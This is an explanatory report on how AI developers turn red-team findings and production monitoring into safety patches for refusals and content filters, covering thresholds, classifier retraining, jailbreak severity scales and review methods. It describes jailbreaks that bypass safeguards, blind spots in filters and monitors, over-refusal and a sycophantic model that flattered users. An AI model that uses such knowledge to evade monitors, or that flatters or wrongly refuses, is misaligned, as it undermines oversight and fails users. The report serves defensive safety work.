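# Safety patches to AI refusals and content filters: how they are made from red-team findings and production monitoring, and how they are validated

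## What a safety patch is and where it is applied

Companies that offer AI models to the public write policies on what the models should help with and what they should decline. Their systems sometimes break these policies, either by giving prohibited help or by refusing ordinary questions. A safety patch is a targeted change to a deployed AI system that corrects a known error of either kind. Developers can apply a patch in several places, because the model that writes the answers is only one of several parts that decide what a user receives. Where they apply it affects how fast the patch works and what else it changes.

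### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026, for help with a laboratory experiment on a respiratory virus. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether the messages concern biology or cybersecurity. A classifier is a smaller model that scores how likely text or images are to fall under a given category, usually a prohibited one. The question also reaches the main model, along with the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. OpenAI has trained the main model to decline certain requests. A refusal, in the strict sense, is the model's own decision to decline all or part of a request.

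If the model starts to answer, further checks apply. On Sol and Terra, the family's two more capable models, activation classifiers monitor the numbers the model computes internally as it generates text. When those numbers resemble the pattern that precedes harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. Material flagged by the topic classifier goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it counts as high risk. Later, automated systems look for suspicious patterns across whole conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper review, sometimes by a person, and the outcome ranges from extra monitoring to a ban.

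The first system built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers beat it by making each half look innocent. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a single classifier that reads both halves together cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic therefore added an earlier check that uses very little computing power, screens all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. This first check can be wrong fairly often, because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but does not yet block anyone.

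A content filter is one or more classifiers plus a rule that blocks or reroutes what they flag. The threshold is the score above which the filter acts. Rerouting to a less capable model is called fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. For developers who build on Claude, fallback is a setting. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that a conversation that has fallen back once may stay with the weaker model for about an hour, so one false alarm can affect several later answers.

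A filter's block and a model's refusal are easy to confuse from the outside. Anthropic's documentation describes them inconsistently. One table lists the model's refusals as ordinary text, while the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes both as arriving with the same "refusal" marker. A complaint that Claude refused something may therefore not show which component needs the patch.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and it is universal if one method unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Trained refusals and content filters work differently, so a jailbreak can get past one and still be stopped by the other. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost exactly the model's score without a jailbreak. In the first round of tests against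 the full system, the attacker completed 10.0%. The jailbreak had bypassed the model's refusals almost entirely, but the filters stopped most of the attempts that got past them. OpenAI trains the refusals and filters separately to make them less likely to share the same weaknesses.

### Right and wrong decisions

Measured against a written policy, every decision by a filter falls into one of four cells.

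| | The filter lets it through | The filter blocks or reroutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allows the item | Correct | False positive |
| The policy prohibits the item | False negative | Correct |

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more prohibited requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose a filter acts on scores of 0.8 and above, and a prohibited request with a score of 0.7 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 catches that request, along with every harmless one that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that score at or above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of prohibited items that score below it. Moving the threshold cannot lower both rates; that requires a classifier that better separates allowed items from prohibited ones.

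In a month of traffic on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in every million. OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of the prohibited biology items in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity items, which leaves false negative rates of 5.2% and 19.4%. OpenAI built that set from deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't show how much the monitoring misses in ordinary use.

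Error rates also differ by subject within one company's products. When a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges the customer only if the request falls in a category where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

The policy often gives no definite answer for an item, although the table assumes that it does. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Some requests are prohibited and some are benign. The rest are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and Anthropic divides these into a high-risk and a low-risk group. The filter should block the prohibited and high-risk groups and allow the benign one. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in the low-risk group but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin against missing something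 worse. Whether a block in that group is an error depends on whether the standard is what Anthropic would like to allow or what it has chosen to block for now.

### Where a patch can go

The system prompt is the quickest place to apply a patch, since changing it means editing text. The clearest published timing comes from a case unrelated to refusals, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous model on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an older model does not fix a newly discovered failure if the older versions share it.

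Changing a threshold also needs no training, but it helps only when the classifier already scores the troublesome items differently from the harmless ones. If the classifier gives a new kind of attack a very low score, no reasonable threshold will catch it, and the developer has to retrain the classifier on new examples. Anthropic retrained its classifier in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the review and the fix took about two weeks.

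Some monitors can be updated without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a written policy as input when they classify an item, so a developer can change their decisions by rewriting the policy. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and says it can update policies there faster than it could retrain a classifier. These monitors are slow and expensive to run, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

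Retraining the main model has the widest effect, because the new behaviour is present in every product that uses the retrained model, including those with no filter. It is also the hardest change to keep narrow, and developers often save it for the next model release. For GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI added training examples covering the points in biology where earlier models had refused too much or too little.

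The remaining option is to change who may use what, without changing the model or how the filters classify content. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations more permissive settings than the public, but keeps some blocks and all monitoring in place for them. Such a rule requires a way to tell the groups apart. When the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone.

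| Place of the patch | Speed | Reach | What it is likely to disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Every conversation that carries the prompt | Answers on unrelated subjects, since the model reads the prompt each time |
| Filter threshold | No training needed | Everything the classifier scores | Harmless requests if it goes down, detection of harmful ones if it goes up |
| Written policy for a monitor that reads it | Faster than retraining a classifier | Everything sent to that monitor | Requests that the new wording covers by accident |
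| Retrained classifier | Weeks | The classifier's subject area | Harmless requests that resemble the new examples |
| Retrained model | Often the next model release | Every use of the model | Potentially any behaviour |
| Access rule | Depends on how fast the developer can verify users | One group of users | People whom the developer places in the wrong group |

### How a patch differs from other changes

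The word "patch" comes from software, where a programmer can usually find the lines that cause an error, replace them and trace which other parts of the program rely on them. The comparison is only partly apt because learned systems contain no such lines. OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier learns a policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. To correct the classifier, developers change the examples and train it again, which adjusts numbers that many of its other decisions also depend on. The correction can therefore change the classifier's behaviour on inputs that nobody checked.

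Anthropic's June fix shows this on a small scale. The retrained classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The GPT-5.6 biology results are less conclusive because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in many ways besides the extra training examples, which may not have caused the changes. The share of harmless requests handled without over-refusal (declining what the policy allows) rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of safe responses to the most severe prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Changes can also interact. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o episode was that several adjustments had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the harm together.

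An account ban differs from a patch because it stops one person but leaves the system unchanged for everyone else. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. It also moves individual accounts to stricter blocking, which is still enforcement if it responds to one user's conduct. A new rule for a whole class of accounts is a patch if it was written because the old settings let prohibited help through.

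Policy changes are harder to distinguish from patches, because a developer might retrain the same classifier and release it the same way in both cases. A change is a patch if it corrects behaviour that broke the policy in force at the time. If the system followed the policy and the developer now wants something else, the policy has changed. After a patch, developers can run the old and new versions on the same labelled examples and compare error rates. After a policy change, some of the labels are different, so an answer that was correct under the old policy may now count as a false negative. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different system cards partly for this reason.

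### Two hard cases

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users. In August it loosened the filter. The new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, and questions about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5.

This change was a patch because it corrected known wrongful blocks, even though Anthropic had accepted them in advance. Anthropic had never regarded a question about a blood test as harmful. It blocked such questions because its classifier could not yet reliably separate them from dangerous ones, and it called these blocks false positives. One could reasonably object that the blocks were intentional and that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules from which the company generates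 training examples. But those rules are a tool for carrying out the policy, and the company's view of what is dangerous stayed much the same. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and opening virology to all users would have been a policy change. The 85% figure counts fallbacks removed, so it does not show how well the new classifier catches harmful requests. Anthropic says only that it still "generally" triggers on them.

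In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons or security systems, even if the question is innocent and nothing in the account suggests violent intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, including detail available elsewhere online. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the announcement came amid growing scrutiny of the risks chatbots pose to young people.

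A change made under public pressure can still be a patch, since outsiders often notice real failures first. In January 2026, the social media platform X restricted its chatbot Grok after a worldwide backlash over sexualised images of women and children. DW reports that the new measures stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction was a patch to the extent that Grok's rules already prohibited such images.

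OpenAI's limit for teenagers could be read as the biology filter in reverse. Helping someone prepare an attack was already against OpenAI's rules, and if the new limit blocks harmless questions only because OpenAI cannot tell which teenager means harm, it is a wider safety margin around an old prohibition. The limit on detail about past attacks is a change of policy. Constantin quotes OpenAI as applying it "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so even a historian with a good reason will get less detail than before, as OpenAI intends.

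## How a red-team report or a production signal becomes a finding to fix

Developers learn about failures from people who attack their systems on purpose and from signals in ordinary use, such as complaints and filter flags. Little of this material is ready to act on when it arrives. A report may describe a reply that nobody can reproduce or that the policy allows. A report or signal becomes a finding once the developer has reproduced the failure, labelled it against the written policy and ranked its severity.

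### Deliberate attacks

A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. Developers hire specialists because a layperson often cannot tell a dangerous answer about a pathogen from a confident but useless one. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which human panels far outperformed automated methods at attacks that unfold over a whole conversation, although newer automated methods now attempt these too. Human red-teamers are expensive, and large crowds of non-experts tend to submit variations on the same template.

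Automated red teaming, which OpenAI used on GPT-5.6, can test a large number of attacks. One model writes an attack, another judges the target's reply, and the result guides the next attempt. The results depend on how accurate the judge is. A judge that searches for listed words is easy to adjust but misses harmful answers phrased in other ways, and a trained classifier is less reliable on kinds of harm it has not seen. Many teams therefore use a general-purpose language model as the judge.

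Bounty programmes invite outsiders to report failures, usually for money. According to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require a nondisclosure agreement for reports about chemical and biological weapons, which may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 takes reports from anyone and allows publication after coordination, but doesn't pay.

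Government institutes get deeper access than bounty hunters. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in repeated rounds, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers could read the reasoning of the company's monitoring models, switch off individual protections and work without risking an account ban. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports.

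Those conditions make testing efficient, but they also limit what the results mean. A red team can show that a failure exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because its attempts are not a sample of what users do. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws its attacks from public contests, put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages are easy to misread because they measure how often attacks already developed by skilled people succeed, not how many users try them.

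A search that finds no jailbreak is also weak evidence that none exists. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's report that 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak of one set of defences. UK AISI later tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and one for longer automated tasks within days. The second result does not refute the first, because the systems and the attackers' methods differed, but it shows that a clean result guarantees little once either changes.

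### Signals from ordinary use

Anthropic listed after-the-fact monitoring and threat intelligence alongside its bounty programme in a 2025 safeguards plan. The first two start from what users did.

User complaints are the simplest signal, and they mostly concern wrongful refusals, since people who receive prohibited help have little reason to object. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contains a typical complaint, in which a request for recent literature on jailbreaks triggered Fable 5's filter and an older model answered instead. Complaint buttons collect very little information about serious failures. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the one in Google's product, they could mark a response as unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

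Classifier flags and account bans give developers far more to study. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (IT-Online, 2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but a change in what Anthropic detected could also have raised the share, and the analysis covered only banned accounts with enough detail to assess.

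Reviewers who see only flagged conversations can measure a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but they cannot find the conversations it missed. To find those, a developer has to review unflagged conversations.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early attempt to do this at scale. A Claude model summarised each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and the model wrote a title and description for each group. Analysts could browse the groups without reading the underlying conversations, and compare the groups with flags from existing classifiers.

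Mismatches between how harmful a group looked and how many flags it had pointed to errors in both directions. Some groups looked harmful but had few flags, and Anthropic found that its classifiers sometimes missed prohibited content when users asked for a translation. Other groups had many flags but looked harmless, including job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. Grouping these cases showed a pattern that the developer could correct, whereas a single complaint about a CV might have looked like bad luck.

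Clio works best on common problems. It hides groups that contain too few users, so one person's unusual and very dangerous conversation may never appear. The model that writes the summaries can also miss what the classifiers miss. Anthropic followed Clio in 2025 with a method for monitoring models that operate a computer. It summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal harm that no single interaction shows, such as thousands of advertisement clicks from one account, which suggest fraud.

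### Privacy limits

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy, but it excludes some of the cases that safety teams most want to see. In 2025, researchers at Google introduced Urania, a system that strengthens this protection with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. Urania adds random noise to provide this guarantee, and the noise obscures small groups more than large ones.

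How long a developer keeps conversations also affects which failures it can find later. When Anthropic revised its consumer terms in August 2025, it extended retention to five years for users who allow training on their chats and kept it at 30 days for those who do not. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. For users who decline training, any failure that went unflagged can therefore be deleted much sooner than one that was flagged. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores little or nothing after answering, so it must catch failures in their traffic as they happen or rely on the customer to report them.

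A developer may be allowed to read a conversation to investigate abuse but not to train on it. The developer can then write new examples of the same problem, but these may be easier to handle than the original.

### How many conversations a developer must read to find a miss

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of harmful conversations. Suppose it also flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, in line with Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A million conversations then divide as follows.

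| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 500 | 999,400 |

A team that reads all 595 flagged conversations finds that 95 are harmful, a precision of 16%. It learns nothing about the other five harmful conversations, which are among the 999,405 that were not flagged, or about one in every 200,000. At a minute per conversation, one person working full time would need more than a year and a half to read 200,000.

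A sample of 200,000 conversations would contain one miss on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none, so finding none would not show that the filter catches everything. The team would have to read about 600,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Estimating the miss rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 misses, which would mean reading about 20 million conversations.

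Developers can reduce this work by reading selectively. Conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold are more likely to include misses, but reading only those leaves out harmful requests that the filter scored very low. A second detector can search the unflagged traffic and pass suspicious cases to people. If it works independently of the filter, the overlap between the two also gives an estimate of the total number of harmful conversations. Say the filter caught 95 harmful conversations and the second detector found 80, of which the filter had caught 76. The filter's catch rate is then about 95%, so its 95 catches imply about 100 harmful conversations in all. But two detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same requests, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated catch rate too high.

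### From signal to finding

The developer first tries to reproduce the failure. This requires the full conversation, the model version, the system prompt and the filter settings, some of which may have changed since the report. The developer also has to repeat the test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works on one try in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and the developer needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. CNAS also recommends testing variants of the attack to see whether the weakness is narrow, and testing other developers' models to see whether they share it.

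Dismissing a report too early can leave an exploitable flaw unfixed. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The center's testers first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, the testers combined the flaws with another weakness and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The flaws didn't involve the product's refusals, but jailbreak reports can be misjudged in the same way.

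Next, reviewers label the failure against the written policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 into four groups and gives long lists of examples for them, but some requests are still hard to label. For instance, debugging malware is prohibited while reverse engineering it is benign, and an analyst's question about why a captured sample crashes in a test environment could count as either. The literature search in Resilient Cyber's complaint is easier to label. Security education is on the benign list, so the block was a false positive.

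When informed reviewers disagree about a label, the policy is probably unclear, and the developer should clarify it before changing the system. Otherwise, a classifier trained on the contradictory labels will reproduce the contradiction. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models refuse cybersecurity requests inconsistently. It proposes rules based on the content of each request, which an organisation can make stricter or looser. Such rules make it easier to tell whether a model has erred, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

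Some labels also become outdated. Anthropic allows many requests to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and aims to block requests to find those that only Fable 5 could find. As other models improve, a request that should have been blocked may later be allowed under the same policy wording, so a label needs a date to be reliable.

### Ranking: the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

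The same engineers have to handle many findings, so developers rank them, often by unpublished criteria. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores each cybersecurity jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic worked on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026).

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
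|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
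| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a report kept confidential | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total determines the band, up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the band but may not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, a single output is dangerous in itself, the weakness has no quick fix, or the jailbreak can be combined with other open findings.

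*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields a basic database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

A third example concerns Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that discovers the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak as severe. The same discovery today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A lower score therefore does not mean that anyone repaired the safeguard.

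### Objections and later versions

Because the baseline moves, when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model count as less severe and the pressure to fix them falls. Anthropic can reply that an attacker gains little from breaking a guarded model when an unguarded one does the same job. That is true of any single jailbreak, but if every company reasoned this way, safeguards could weaken across the industry.

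Adding the scores causes a different problem, because a secret technique with a very large capability gain can get the same total as a well-known trick with a small one. Reviewers can raise the secret technique's score but cannot lower the well-known trick's. A technique's discoverability also rises overnight if someone publishes it. A technique reported confidentially scores zero for discoverability, even though another attacker may find it independently. This gives developers that already insist on nondisclosure agreements another reason to do so.

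Resilient Cyber objects that the scale leaves out where the model is deployed and whether anyone is exploiting the jailbreak. The same technique matters far more against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber compares the scale to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which organisations used for years to decide what to repair first even though it ignores whether attackers are using a flaw. It also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a security non-profit, did the work. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so this is partly a rival's argument. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, which has no such stake, makes a similar complaint.

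Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want outside experts to hear appeals, because a developer that grades its own failures has reason to understate them. CNAS would have the US government do the grading. Its proposal, published shortly before Anthropic's, also scores whether a jailbreak keeps working through longer conversations and extended autonomous work, which the CJS scale does not score separately. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead scores a jailbreak by the share of vendors and models affected, the range of subjects on which it works and the quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects 60% of vendors and 70% of models, works on two-thirds of subjects and has an output quality of 80% scores 6.95 out of 10. The score leaves out whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

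In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its four factors closely resemble Anthropic's, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write it. Each factor is rated from 0 to 3, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. That should prevent a trivial jailbreak from rating highly just because it is well known. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak rated zero is not necessarily harmless, and it leaves such cases to ordinary security practice.

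Adoption is still limited. Kumari, in *Explained*, notes that the Forum still has to test the framework against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings. The objection about ownership also remains, because the Forum's members develop the models it would rate.

### Deciding whether to patch

After a finding is ranked high, the developer still has to choose how to respond. Some of UK AISI's reports to OpenAI led to product changes, others to fixes to policy enforcement, and others to further training of classifiers. CNAS adds stronger measures for the most serious cases, such as limiting access to verified users or withdrawing the model from public use.

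It can also be reasonable to leave a finding unfixed, such as when another layer already stops the attack or the only available fix would block many harmless users to prevent a minor harm. Anthropic excludes some reports from the process from the start. For example, it does not treat a technique that makes Claude reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, because it publishes those prompts itself.

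Wrongful blocks need a separate ranking because none of these severity scales covers them. An engineer who works through findings in order of CJS level will never reach a blocked question about a CV. The most important factors for these errors are how often they happen and what the user loses. Both are easier to learn from production data than they are for missed harms, because every wrongful block by a filter is already among the flagged items. A reviewer who reads a random sample of 600 flagged conversations and finds 500 harmless ones has a fair estimate, within a few days, of how often the filter's flags are wrong.

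## Updating the content filter

To address a finding through the content filter, a developer can move the threshold or retrain the classifier. After retraining, the developer also chooses a new threshold, because the retrained classifier scores prompts differently.

### Moving the threshold compared with retraining

Suppose reviewers have labelled eight prompts. The classifier gives the four harmful ones scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.48, and the four harmless ones scores of 0.55, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.12. With a threshold of 0.60, the filter misses the harmful prompt at 0.48. A threshold of 0.45 catches all four harmful prompts but also blocks the harmless one at 0.55. No threshold sorts all eight correctly, because the harmless prompt at 0.55 scores higher than the harmful one at 0.48.

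The developer then retrains the classifier on more harmless prompts of the same kind, and the score of 0.55 falls to 0.35. If the other scores stay the same, a threshold of 0.45 now classifies every example correctly.

| | Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower threshold and retrained classifier | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

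A developer that cannot retrain right away may still choose the lower threshold, knowing that the prompt at 0.55 is probably harmless. Such prompts form a safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The threshold still needs a margin after retraining. The lowest harmful score in the example is 0.48, so a reworded version of the same attack might score 0.43 and get past a threshold of 0.45. A threshold of 0.40 would stop it but would also block the harmless prompt at 0.41. The width of the margin should depend on how much damage a missed attack could do and how many people the extra blocks would affect.

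### The steps of an update

A full update has seven steps.

1. Collect the prompts and replies that the filter got wrong.
2. Have a language model write variants of them, so that the classifier does not simply memorise the original wording.
3. Label the examples by the filter's constitution, its written rules on what to block and what to allow.
4. Add harmless prompts that look similar to the harmful ones.
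5. Retrain the classifier on the old and new examples together.
6. Set the threshold on held-out harmless traffic, meaning conversations that the developer kept out of the training data.
7. Release the new classifier and threshold.

### Collecting examples from real traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an early account of learning from production traffic, describes OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Public datasets were a poor substitute for real traffic because they were mostly short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users sent much longer prompts. But harmful prompts were rare in the traffic. Only 0.04% of a sample involved self-harm, so a labeller who read 10,000 random prompts would have found about four such prompts.

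The team therefore used the existing classifier to choose which prompts people should label. After masking personal details, they scored a large random sample of traffic and picked some prompts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In a test of this method, about 40% of the chosen prompts belonged to at least one prohibited category, compared with 3.4% of prompts chosen purely at random. The share of hateful threats, the rarest category, was 22 times as high as with random selection.

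Only the random sample can include harmful prompts that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, unless a user or a red team reports them.

Markov and colleagues found that training on real traffic made a content filter much more accurate. Adding 60,000 labelled production prompts to a training set of public and synthetic examples raised the filter's accuracy score from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm. The score combines the precision of the flags with the share of harmful items caught, across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

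### Labels and look-alikes

New examples help only if their labels are right. OpenAI held regular meetings about cases where its outside labellers and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions to settle them. It also found that overall agreement was a poor measure of a labeller's work. If 999 prompts in 1,000 are harmless, someone who marks everything as harmless agrees with the auditor 99.9% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead checked a few items that the labeller had marked as prohibited and a few that the classifier had scored above 50%.

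To find errors in older labels, the team split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They treated a label as suspect if the score contradicted it. Auditors read a sample of the suspect cases, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, people relabelled all the suspect cases.

A classifier can learn false associations from correctly labeled data. OpenAI's training data contained 21 examples with the phrase "all immigrants", of which 17 were hateful, and the classifier sometimes flagged the phrase even when it appeared alone. An earlier version rated the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Before each release, OpenAI's staff red-teamed the new version to look for more such errors.

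To correct these errors, OpenAI wrote sentence templates containing an insult and filled in the subject with either a real group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. Only the sentences about people were hateful, so the filter could not predict the label from the insult or the word "black" alone. Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI had given each category its own output layers to limit interference, but the same examples lowered the score for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093, a decline that testing only hate would have missed.

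Markov and colleagues added twice as many machine-written examples as they had human-labelled ones. They labelled the machine-written examples according to the instructions used to generate them, without checking the labels, and performance fell. They suspect that such data helps mainly when a developer has few labelled examples to begin with.

### Training from a constitution

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers relied much more heavily on machine-written examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from two plain-language lists, one of harmful content and one of harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes household products, school chemistry and many subjects unrelated to chemistry. They base each training example on an entry from one of the lists, and that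 list determines the example's label.

A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse writes questions for every entry, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labelled as harmful content would be incorrect training data for the classifier. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds a fixed set of harmless questions and answers from contractors and trains two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

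As the model writes an answer, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold, but some harmful text could get through first. The team cut off blocked answers at the point where the system would have stopped them and found that the block came too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

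With this method, a developer can patch the filter by changing its constitution. The developer adds or sharpens a harmful entry when a red team finds a gap, and adds a harmless entry when users report wrongful blocks. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that the previous version had blocked too often and then retraining. Anthropic took a similar approach in August 2026, when it rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology filter.

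Including examples from the harmless list also improved the filter's robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, even though none of those examples shows an attack. If a classifier gives high scores to many harmless prompts, the developer has to set a high threshold to limit false positives, and more attacks then score below it. Once the harmless prompts score lower, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without blocking more users.

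For the prototype classifier, Anthropic had a model generate new attacks, along with harmless questions on related subjects. It left this material out of the later version because many of the "harmless" questions were so close to the prohibited categories that their labels were unreliable. The classifiers performed best when the team built them from a model with no safety training, probably because safety training had already taught the other candidates a broader definition of harm that conflicted with the constitution.

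### Setting the threshold

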